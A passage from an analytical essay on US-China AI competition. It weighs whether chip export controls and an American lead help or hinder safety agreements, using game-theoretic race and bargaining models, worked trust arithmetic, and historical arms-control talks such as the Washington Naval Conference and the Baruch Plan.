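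Tegmark objects to the attempt to get ahead, particularly the plan for democracies to scale up AI quickly. In an ordinary arms race, the winner is better off than the loser. He calls this one a "suicide race" because he thinks both countries lose if either finishes, since companies are closer to building AI that can do nearly all human mental work than to knowing how to control it. He says a Western bid for a lead "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, but he offers no evidence about how Beijing makes such decisions.

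He proposes that each country adopt strict safety standards in its own interest, as countries did for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that met the standards, but would have to hold back more general systems until they could show quantitatively that those systems were safe. The two governments could harmonise their rules afterwards. The plan's main attraction is that neither government would need to trust the other at the start. It would appeal less to someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is more likely than a loss of control over AI, because that person would still see a reason to race.

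### Why a proposal for limits could look like a trap

Chip controls could damage diplomacy even if American officials never mentioned a race. A government might propose a cap on AI development because it sincerely fears AI or only because it wants to keep China behind, and a Chinese official can't tell which from the proposal alone. If the United States has spent four years withholding chips to slow China down, that official has good reason to suspect the second motive.

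MacCarthy and Schonander give an example from outside chip policy, a restriction on publishing powerful models for anyone to download. Such a restriction could make sense on safety grounds, because users can remove a published model's safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. But nearly all Chinese models are open in this way, and Chinese companies rely on openness to spread their technology abroad, so the restriction would hurt them far more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see American pressure for such a restriction as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry, and they advise Washington not to press for it.

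In 2026 the United States also began to withhold models. In April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in widely used software. The company gave some organisations early access so that they could repair their systems, and by July the scheme included 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. The US government later restricted foreign use of the most capable version. There were good security reasons for this, since a tool that finds weaknesses can also be used to exploit them. But American restrictions now extend to cyber defence, one of the subjects on which the two governments have most reason to cooperate.

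Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is one of the few critics who blame the controls directly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to the May memo, he writes that tighter chip controls "will undermine cooperation", especially if governments later want to use chips to verify an agreement. He adds that the controls may still be justified, and asks only that Anthropic admit the harm to cooperation. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* goes further and criticises both the controls and treating AI as an arms race. It warns that denying China chips will speed up Chinese development of alternatives. If so, the United States could undermine cooperation and later lose the leverage the controls provide.

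Critics also worry about the people in Beijing who want talks. An official who favours limits on AI has to persuade colleagues that the United States would observe them too, and each new control or speech about victory gives those colleagues a reason to doubt it. This is plausible, but none of these critics identifies a Chinese official or institution that lost an argument in this way. Any such effect also seems to have limits. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that China invested more in AI safety between 2024 and 2026, while most of the controls were in force. The Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, developed its own tests for extreme risks. The controls might have reduced this work, but they evidently didn't stop it.

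### Why China might doubt an American promise

Even if both governments wanted restraint, China would have to believe the United States would keep its word once it was far ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one can't trust the other to honour it after the balance of power shifts.

*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* shows how uncertain the American promise is by listing what the United States might do with a lead of a year or two. It could sabotage or bomb Chinese AI programmes, share its own technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. The essay also questions why anyone who prefers one of these options is so sure that the government of the day would choose it. Beijing has at least as much reason to question this. Aschenbrenner may sincerely want to offer China a generous settlement, but he won't decide whether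 the United States does so.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think both countries would rather hold back than race. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these numbers, holding back requires little trust. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%.

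But in these numbers, being left behind is only slightly worse than a race between equals. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that superintelligence would put the loser at the winner's mercy, which they call a worst case for any state. If being left behind is worth −100 instead of 0, a country needs to be about 93% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. They would reply that a race is also terrible, because it could lead to war or to a loss of control. If a mutual race is worth −90, the required confidence falls to about 56%. The required confidence therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose a race than to be in one.

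The example also gives both countries the same payoffs, but a large American lead would make them unequal. The United States would still be ahead if China cheated and would have time to respond, whereas China might never catch up if the United States cheated. China would therefore need much more confidence in the deal than the United States.

Katzke and Futerman expect verification to supply that confidence, since satellites can see large data centres, and auditors and whistleblowers can report what happens inside. But detecting cheating helps only if there is still time to respond. A country that is two years behind could see the other break the agreement and have no good response. This is the critics' best argument against seeking a very large lead, and it doesn't depend on Beijing misunderstanding anything. It is much weaker against a lead of a few months.

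Katzke and Futerman blame only the pursuit of a decisive lead for closing off agreement. They say a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. That is true in principle, but the same chips serve both purposes, so Chinese officials can't tell from a refused export licence which one the US is pursuing.

### Whether the controls caused the distrust

The critics show several ways rhetoric and controls could produce distrust, but they offer little evidence that this has happened in China. Katzke and Futerman reason from assumptions about how states behave. Arbel and Tokson quote American politicians but don't examine how anyone in Beijing reacted to them. An older rivalry over military power and trade could instead have produced the distrust, the controls and the rhetoric. American officials introduced the controls partly because they already distrusted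 China.

The first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, are more useful evidence. According to Singer, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The controls clearly got in the way of that meeting. But Singer adds that in 2024 only the American side took the most extreme risks seriously. If he is right, the meeting might have achieved little even without the controls.

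If McGuire is right that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get American technology, the controls make China more willing to join the talks but less interested in discussing safety. That would still be an obstacle to a safety agreement, but the critics describe a different one, that China stays away because it fears a trap.

The timing of Anthropic's memo doesn't help the critics much either. The company published it on 14 May 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, called it "inexplicably ill-timed". Yet five days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI. This is weak evidence, because a company's memo isn't government policy and talks are the least demanding kind of agreement. Still, Beijing was evidently willing to ignore some unwelcome language when it wanted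 to meet.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that a lack of bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate constraint on the talks than mistrust. It notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had not issued a matching statement. If American agencies aren't ready to hold the talks, easing the export controls won't fix that problem.

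### Trading chips for safety

Critics who blame the controls can propose a chips-for-safety trade, in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced chips and Beijing would make commitments on AI safety in return. The best argument for this trade is that it could reduce Beijing's suspicion of a trap. A government that only wanted to keep China behind would not sell it better chips, so the offer would give Beijing some evidence that Washington really cared about safety.

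Mallaby would consider such a trade. The Wire China reports that he called the controls a failure in a New York Times essay and urged the two countries to reach a safety agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026) reports that he considers the race a dead heat, partly because Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres.

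If he is right, Washington would lose little by giving up the controls, but Beijing might not concede much to have them lifted. The trade makes most sense if the controls are a nuisance for China but do little for the American lead. For example, Chinese companies might be keeping up but spending a great deal on rented and smuggled chips. If the controls are what keeps the United States ahead, Beijing would value their removal more, but Washington would have more reason to keep them.

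The H200 shows how hard it is to find the right offer. The published conditions for selling it to China include nothing about AI safety. Beijing itself has held up hundreds of thousands of the chips, so it is unlikely to make large concessions for more. A serious offer would probably have to include Blackwell chips or chipmaking tools. Congress could also take the decision away from the president. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a set of export control bills in April, and a president can't easily trade away restrictions that Congress has written into law.

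Singer thinks Washington should reject a chips-for-safety deal in 2026 "just as it was rejected in 2024". He doesn't go through the reasons, but his account of China's growing interest in safety suggests one. If Chinese laboratories have begun to test for extreme risks because they are worried about them, the United States would be trading chips for something it already gets. A deal might also give Beijing a reason to hold back safety measures until it was offered something in return. This objection applies to testing and safeguards, but not to a cap on compute, which China is unlikely to adopt without a concession.

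### Keeping chips out of the talks

Like McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks, but they take no side on whether to tighten them. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each country would then do what it thought sensible, without negotiating with the other. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted that rule for its own reasons, so the two governments had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

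Sharing safety techniques could still help a rival build better AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. Its example is a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use. Singer would exclude some subjects from sharing, such as specialist biological knowledge and the methods developers use to try to extract sensitive data from models.

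This approach avoids the trap by asking China for very little. Each government can want dialogue, an incident channel or a declaration regardless of what the other does, so the approach could produce those. It can't produce a verified limit, because each government would accept one only if the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge this and say the talks should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms. They would postpone discussing red lines until the two sides had built some trust.

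China also has to agree to separate tracks. Leaving the controls off the agenda suits Washington, because they then stay in place, but the Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted to discuss them. In return, MacCarthy and Schonander ask Washington never to use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. That would be a real concession to Chinese fears, though China would have to trust Washington to keep its word.

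### Whether the damage is already done

Some supporters of the controls argue that it is too late to restore goodwill by easing them. When alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether the partial lifting of the controls was good or bad for humanity, someone replied that the diplomatic cost is already "priced in". On this view, China drew its conclusions about the controls long ago, and easing them now would give away leverage without restoring trust. The argument is therefore that Washington should give them up only as part of a deal.

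The metaphor comes from financial markets, where it supports the opposite conclusion. If investors already expect bad news, its arrival doesn't move the price, but unexpected good news does. If Beijing expects tight controls indefinitely, a decision to relax them should change its mind more than another restriction would. How much more depends on why Beijing thinks Washington relaxed them. Because Nvidia had lobbied, Beijing could easily have attributed the H200 decision to the company's wish to sell chips.

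Relations between countries can also recover from much worse than export controls. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, and in 2000 the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations. But that recovery took half a century, which would be too slow if superintelligence arrives within a few years, as some people expect.

Supporters of the controls have a stronger argument about leverage. If Washington relaxes the controls first and asks for safety commitments afterwards, China has no need to offer any. But this argument supports trading chips for safety commitments at least as well as it supports keeping the controls. It also doesn't show that further restrictions do no harm. However much the rules of 2022 to 2024 had already damaged trust, the remote-access rule took away something that Chinese companies could still legally do.

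## What models of racing, bargaining and trust imply

Both sides of this dispute make claims about how rivals behave, and game theorists have built simple mathematical models of versions of these claims. The models show that several arguments about leads depend on unstated assumptions.

### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

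A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its own safety below the leader's by more than the lead, so its payoff would be at most the leader's safety minus the lead. If it stays behind, its payoff is the leader's safety multiplied by (1 − enmity). The leader therefore sets its safety at the lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, because the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking at or below that level.

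For example, suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.3, where 1 is all the ground a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%.

This supports the defenders' claim that a lead increases safety. It also shows that Amodei's rule, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, would be exactly right when enmity is 1. At lower enmity, a leader can slow down by more than its lead, because the runner-up would rather lose to a careful rival than win with a dangerous system of its own.

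But chip controls and rhetoric about a US lead could raise enmity as well as widen the lead. Suppose controls widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 0.6 to 0.5. In this model, a wider lead makes the race safer only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous. With maximum enmity and capabilities that vary by as much as precautions can slow a team down, the modeled chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

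Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the same two-team case, this ignorance lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%. Other models suggest that the effect depends on what the teams learn. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Trager (2024) cites work in which a competitor gives up when it discovers it is far behind, which lowers the risk. Trager also cites work in which a competitor that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability and too little into safety. American warnings that China is about to catch up could therefore raise the risk if they are exaggerated.

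### When the country behind gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the more capable team always wins when everyone's capability is known, so the runner-up has no reason to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the runner-up a reason. Two states learn about a dangerous technology at a pace that depends partly on luck, and in every round each can deploy it or wait. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state its best chance of winning, but the state understands that version least, so that version is the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits will eventually learn to deploy the technology safely, unless its rival wins first.

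In a simplified, one-round version with invented numbers, the weaker state will certainly lose if it waits. If it gambles by deploying now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing anyway. It will gamble if it considers defeat more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning is only 2% and the chance of disaster is still 10%, it will gamble only if it considers defeat more than 83% as bad as a disaster.

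The danger is therefore greatest when the country behind is both hostile and capable. In that case the shared risk would fall if that country caught up, because it could then compete with technology it understood better. If it is only moderately hostile, or so far behind that a gamble would almost certainly fail, catching up raises the risk. A leader that expects its rival to gamble may also become reckless, deploying early to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

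Anthropic's claim that a close race is worse for safety than a large American lead therefore holds only under some conditions. China has many good engineers and its models are months behind, so it looks more like a capable rival than a hopeless one. Tighter chip controls could make China more desperate, but they could also deprive it of the compute it would need for a successful gamble. The model includes three levels of knowledge but doesn't measure time, so it can't show whether a lead of 12 to 24 months would be large enough to discourage China or only large enough to frustrate it.

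Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to argue generally for widening or narrowing gaps between great powers. They think reducing enmity may work better, and in their model higher enmity never lowers the risk.

They also found that making a dangerous technology safer can backfire. A state that held back its most powerful system because of the risk may deploy it once the risk falls a little. This matters for proposals that the US and China share safety techniques. Sharing is most likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals may already be deploying their riskiest systems, but those rivals are also the least likely to share.

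### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

Neither race model includes the option of an agreement. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon, gives the standard account of why rivals fail to reach a deal. Because war harms both sides, there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to bluff about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

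He explains the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing whoever cheats, but that doesn't work here because the first betrayal kills the victim, who then can't retaliate.

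In the security dilemma, as Fearon describes it, states become suspicious because they can't observe each other's motives, or because they know that motives can change. A commitment problem, by contrast, can remain even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. Better communication might therefore help if Beijing misreads American intentions, but it won't help if Beijing correctly sees that a future American government would be free to break an agreement and would gain by doing so.

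In his classic 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI chips meet the second condition, since the same chip can run a shopping site or help plan a cyberattack.

Powell (2006) argues that when states seem to be fighting over something indivisible, the conflict is better understood as a commitment problem. Superintelligence might seem indivisible because the winner would get everything. On Powell's view, the United States and China could still divide its benefits if only one of them built it, but that country might not hand over the other's share.

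### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how a lead affects the amount of trust that China would need. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 to the US and China together, a race carries a 20% risk that both lose everything, and an agreement cuts that risk to 5%. The expected total is then 80 with a race and 95 with an agreement, so an agreement gives the two countries another 15 to share.

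China's fallback, the payoff it can expect without an agreement, depends on its chance of winning the race. If the United States would win with probability 0.6, China's fallback is 0.4 × 80, or 32. If the American lead grows and that probability rises to 0.85, China's fallback drops to 12. An agreement that splits the gain of 15 equally offers China its fallback plus 7.5, which is 39.5 with the smaller American lead and 19.5 with the larger one.

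Suppose that the United States might break its promise, and that China would then be left with nothing. Signing is worth China's share multiplied by the probability that the United States keeps its promise, and China should sign only if that exceeds its fallback. The probability must therefore be above 0.81 (32 ÷ 39.5) with the smaller lead and above 0.62 (12 ÷ 19.5) with the larger lead.

China needs less trust in the second case because it risks a fallback of 12 instead of 32 when it signs, for the same bonus of 7.5.

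The result changes if the countries divide the whole 95 in proportion to their chances of winning. China is then offered 38 or 14.25, and it needs the same trust in both cases:

| | US wins a race with probability 0.6 | US wins a race with probability 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| China's fallback | 32 | 12 |
| China's share if the gain is split equally | 39.5 | 19.5 |
| Trust China needs | 0.81 | 0.62 |
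| China's share if the 95 is divided by the odds | 38 | 14.25 |
| Trust China needs | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A lead therefore lowers the trust that China needs only if the leader shares enough of the gain. With the larger lead, China's bonus has to be above about 2.8, or China will need more trust than it did with the smaller lead and an equal split. If the leader used its strength to offer China only 12.5, China would need to be 96% sure of American good faith. Aschenbrenner's proposal to make an offer once victory is certain runs this risk, because a country that has already won has little reason to be generous.

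The example also allows a fairer comparison of how chip controls might help and hurt diplomacy. Under the equal split, the larger lead reduces the trust China needs by 0.19. Suppose China put the chance of the United States keeping its word at 0.75 before the controls, which wasn't enough for a deal. If the controls reduce that estimate to 0.65, an agreement becomes possible. If they reduce it to 0.50, China's trust falls further short of what it needs than before. The controls help only if they reduce China's trust by less than they reduce the trust required. If the countries divide the benefits according to the odds, the controls don't reduce the trust required at all, so any distrust they cause only makes agreement harder.

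### How the danger of the race changes the bargain

The example keeps the risk of racing at 20% however large the lead is, but the race models give good reason to think the risk would change. If the larger lead let the United States be more careful and the risk fell to 10%, racing would be worth 90 and agreement would add only 5. China's fallback would be 13.5 and an equal split of that gain would give it 16, so the trust it needs would rise from 0.62 to 0.84.

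If the larger lead instead makes China desperate and the risk rises to 30%, racing is worth 70 and agreement adds 25. China's fallback is then worth 10.5 and it is offered 23, so it needs a trust level of only 0.46.

Defenders often claim both that a lead makes the race safer and that it makes an agreement easier to reach. In this example the two effects work against each other, because a safer race leaves less for an agreement to improve. (Someone who mainly wants to avoid a disaster might be happy with the safer race and no treaty.)

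The assumption that a broken promise would leave China with nothing is also very strong. Fearon argues in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even AI able to match people at most mental work is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. He doubts that it could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or provide a perfect defence against them. If he is right, the loser of an AI race would still have a way to protect itself.

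Suppose China's nuclear weapons guarantee it 10, whatever the United States does. Under the original equal split, the trust China needs falls from 0.81 to 0.75 with the smaller lead, and from 0.62 to 0.21 with the larger one. Anything else China could keep after a betrayal, such as chips already delivered, would have a similar effect, but only if Beijing believed it could keep it. Another contributor to the collection, Karl Mueller, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. If the Chinese government believed American AI was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it would act as if a betrayal would leave it with nothing.

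### Whether the leader would keep paying

So far, this section has treated the chance that the United States keeps its word only as China's estimate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) examines when a leader would want to keep its side of a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

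In one model, a leader and a weaker rival both research AI, and eventually one of them may make a transformative breakthrough. Research also causes accidents that harm both. The two can make a deal in which the rival stops researching and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

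When ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a large gap prevents a race, because a country that is far enough behind gives up. When they are worth more, the weaker country would keep researching however far behind it was. A deal then depends more on the leader's incentives, and may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both countries keep the deal if the leader is two steps ahead. At one step, the weaker country would rather race, since it has a good chance of catching up. At three steps or more, the leader would rather stop sharing, since it will probably win anyway. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, no gap prevents a race. AI already has large commercial and military value, so it would be unsafe to assume that China would give up.

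This is a more serious problem for seeking a very large lead than hurt feelings in Beijing. Under an equal split, a lead reduces how much China needs to trust the United States, but it can also make the United States less trustworthy by making Chinese retaliation less frightening. In the worked example, however, a larger lead also reduces the gain from cheating. The United States gains exactly what it had promised China, which is 39.5 with the smaller lead and 19.5 with the larger one.

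Whether the leader offers money or technology also matters. If the leader pays the rival money not to race, the gap grows until the rival can no longer catch up, and the leader can then stop paying. The rival foresees this and may refuse the deal. Paying everything in advance doesn't solve this, because the rival can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology works better in some of these cases because it keeps the rival strong enough to resume racing if the leader cheats.

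Stafford and Trager's model is about knowledge, but their reasoning suggests a problem for a chips-for-safety trade. Chips in a Chinese data centre keep working if the deal collapses, so they preserve China's ability to retaliate. Washington can, however, cut off compute that Chinese companies rent from American firms. It would probably find rented compute safer to offer, but Beijing would have good reason to value it less.

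The bargain can survive even if one side can't observe whether the other is complying, but only in some conditions, such as when the breakthrough is probably far off. The weaker country gives up its chance of making the breakthrough while the leader continues towards it, so the bargain isn't the verified limit that many safety advocates want. Beijing would have to accept second place permanently, which is roughly what the critics say it fears.

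### Which gestures could build trust

If the problem is partly uncertainty about motives, the United States could try to show that it is sincere. Words alone do little, since a government that planned to cheat would say the same things. Fearon explains that a signal is informative only if it requires a sacrifice that a less determined state would be unwilling to make. Governments usually use such signals to show that they will fight, for example by mobilising troops.

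Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, applied the same reasoning to reassurance. A state that wants its rival's trust should make a concession that an aggressive state in its position would refuse. The concession must be large enough to rule out a bluff, but small enough to avoid disaster if the rival exploits it.

By this standard, softer speeches about AI would reassure Beijing very little, because leaders risk almost nothing by giving them. Hard speeches may reveal more. Fearon notes that leaders can make a commitment credible by making it politically damaging at home to back down. A promise to voters to win the AI race does this. Rhetoric could therefore destroy trust more easily than it restores it, and dropping the hard rhetoric would recover only part of the lost trust.

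Relaxing chip controls would be a better signal, as long as Beijing believed that Washington was giving up something it valued. Tight controls do some damage to trust even if they have a good military justification, because Beijing might expect a government that wanted to reassure it to forgo some of them. Observers there could reasonably become more suspicious even if they understood the justification.

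None of this solves a pure commitment problem, because a concession can show that the present American government is sincere but not what the next one will do.

### Why inspection can be too revealing

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that inspections, which states might use in place of trust, create a dilemma. An inspector has to see enough to catch cheating, but may also see weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, two states may fail to agree on arms control that both want.

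Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this to AI, which they place in an arms control "dead zone", in their essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Military and civilian AI are closely mixed and often do the same things, so monitoring one would expose secrets about the other. Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to separate from civilian activity because they need recognisable facilities with few other uses. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. They don't think governments should try to control AI as a whole.

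Katzke and Futerman disagree in the case of the most extreme systems. They think inspectors could watch a project to build superintelligence without learning everything else, because it would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI and wouldn't be part of a country's wider economy.

Their view requires superintelligence to come from a separate, unusual project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. If it comes instead from companies improving the models they already sell, the same data centre could both serve customers and train a forbidden system, and Vaynman and Volpe would be closer to the truth. So far, the most advanced models have come from this kind of commercial development. Whether anyone could check how chips are used without learning too much else is partly an engineering question.

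A lead also affects this dilemma, because the country ahead has more secrets to lose to foreign inspectors and the country behind has more to fear from undetected cheating. The United States might therefore want light inspection of its own laboratories, while China might need thorough inspection before signing.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

The worked example assumes that both countries know who is ahead and by how much. Suppose instead that Washington thinks it would win with probability 0.85, while Beijing puts the American chance at 0.6. Washington then values racing at 68, so it will leave China no more than 27 of the 95. Beijing values racing at 32 and won't accept less. They can't agree, even if each trusts the other completely and both know that the race is more dangerous than a deal.

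A lead helps bargaining in the way defenders expect only if the weaker country accepts that it is behind. Washington can't prove its lead by announcing it, because it has a motive to exaggerate. It could offer proof, such as access to an unreleased model, but that might help China catch up. Chip controls don't provide clear proof. They show what Washington wants to withhold, but a Chinese official could take them as a sign of either US confidence or US worry about losing.

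### Governments and companies aren't single players

All these calculations treat the United States and China as single decision-makers with fixed aims. But one American administration may sign an agreement that a later one has to keep, and Congress or the courts could undo part of it. Beijing's view of American reliability therefore depends partly on how it expects American elections to turn out. Tightening or loosening chip export controls this year would change that view only a little.

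Interests within each country complicate the split of the gain. An agreement might benefit the United States overall but cost Nvidia or an AI laboratory a great deal of money, and those companies can lobby against it. Other companies might lobby for a deal because they want to sell to China. Chinese leaders also have to satisfy their own industries and security agencies, and a ministry that gets none of China's share, whether that share is 39.5 or 19.5, may have less reason to support an agreement.

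Domestic politics could also make the generous split the hardest to choose. The worked example favours a lead when the stronger country gives the weaker one more than its bargaining position would require. A president who had promised voters victory over China in order to build that lead would have to defend the concession to them.

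## Past arms talks held under technology denial

Several times in the past century, governments have negotiated limits on weapons while one of them was far ahead or was withholding technology from the other. Four of these cases are famous. The fifth, a little-remembered 1990s dispute over supercomputers, comes closest to a trade of chips for safety.

| Talks | Who was ahead | What the stronger side withheld or threatened | Result |
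|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22 | The United States, in its capacity to build warships | It could outbuild the others | Battleship limits of 5:5:3 for the US, Britain and Japan |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, which had the only atomic bombs | The knowledge needed to make them | No agreement |
| Missile talks, 1981–87 | The Soviet Union in medium-range missiles, the West in computing | NATO threatened to deploy 572 missiles; a separate embargo covered advanced technology | A verified ban on the whole class of missile |
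| Iran nuclear talks, 2012–15 | The United States and its partners, economically | Oil income and access to banks | Verified limits on Iran in return for sanctions relief |
| Nuclear test ban, 1995–96 | The United States, in supercomputers | Supercomputers for Russian weapons laboratories | Both signed, but only Russia ratified |

### The navy that could outbuild the others

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleship programmes, and the United States could afford to build the most. President Warren Harding at first favoured a major build-up to gain an edge before any conference on limits, according to The National Interest's *The Boldness of Charles Evans Hughes*. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, thought this would only make the others build more, and he won the argument. McGuire and his critics have roughly the same disagreement today.

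Hughes opened the conference by proposing a ten-year halt to battleship construction and naming the ships that each country should scrap or stop building. "Preparation for offensive naval war will stop now," he said. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that the head of the British delegation called his proposals "bold and statesmanlike". The United States was the strongest country and also gave up the most. Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts its sacrifice at 771,000 tons of large warships, against 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. This is close to the reassuring signal that Kydd describes, because a country seeking to dominate the Pacific would have kept its ships.

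Japan accepted three battleships for every five American ones in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. Without stronger bases, neither could easily use its fleet against Japan at the start of a war. The National Interest concludes that the deal left Japan with the dominant navy in its region. Hughes gave up little, because he expected Congress to refuse the money for those bases anyway. Japan thus agreed to second place, which critics of the lead strategy doubt a weaker power would ever do, but on terms that made that position fairly safe.

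Money explains much of this, even without the American lead. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had already decided that naval spending "must be cut down", and many people believed that arms races had helped to cause the First World War. But Britain feared the cost partly because of what the Americans could build. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* cites a telegram from the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, showing fear that failure at Washington would force Britain into a global arms race. So the American lead probably did help, mostly through the threat of future ships.

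During the conference, Hughes also regularly received Japanese diplomatic messages decoded by the "Black Chamber", an American code-breaking bureau described in the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* (2012). It is hard to say how much of his success came from the fleet and how much from these messages.

The treaty left heavy cruisers and submarines without limits, so the three navies competed in those instead. In January 1936 Japan walked out of the talks meant to renew the system, and the Los Angeles Times wrote, "So now for a naval race!" American and British leaders took the walkout calmly because they were sure they could beat Japan in a race, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, but within six years their countries were at war with Japan.

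### The monopolist's offer

In 1946 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, had predicted that this lead would last three or four years at most, and thought that only international agreements could provide security after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

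The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch made its terms harsher. He demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for any country that broke the rules, and he wanted to stop the Soviet Union from vetoing that punishment in the Security Council.

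Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and measures to check compliance afterward. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, records both proposals. Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, while Gromyko's would have required it to give them up before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union.

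The Carnegie Endowment explains the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan in terms familiar to critics of the chip controls. Stalin was close to having his own bomb and wouldn't accept a plan that might have "locked in" the American advantage, even briefly. Truman and Baruch wouldn't compromise either.

But Stalin might have refused any terms. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* covers documents from his own files on the negotiations of late 1946. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paid careful attention to the Soviet position without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. If so, a more generous American plan would have changed little. There is some evidence on the other side. A former adviser to the French delegation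 recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a 1947 Soviet proposal much like the later Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed. That proposal could have been sincere, or a way to look reasonable while Soviet scientists finished their bomb.

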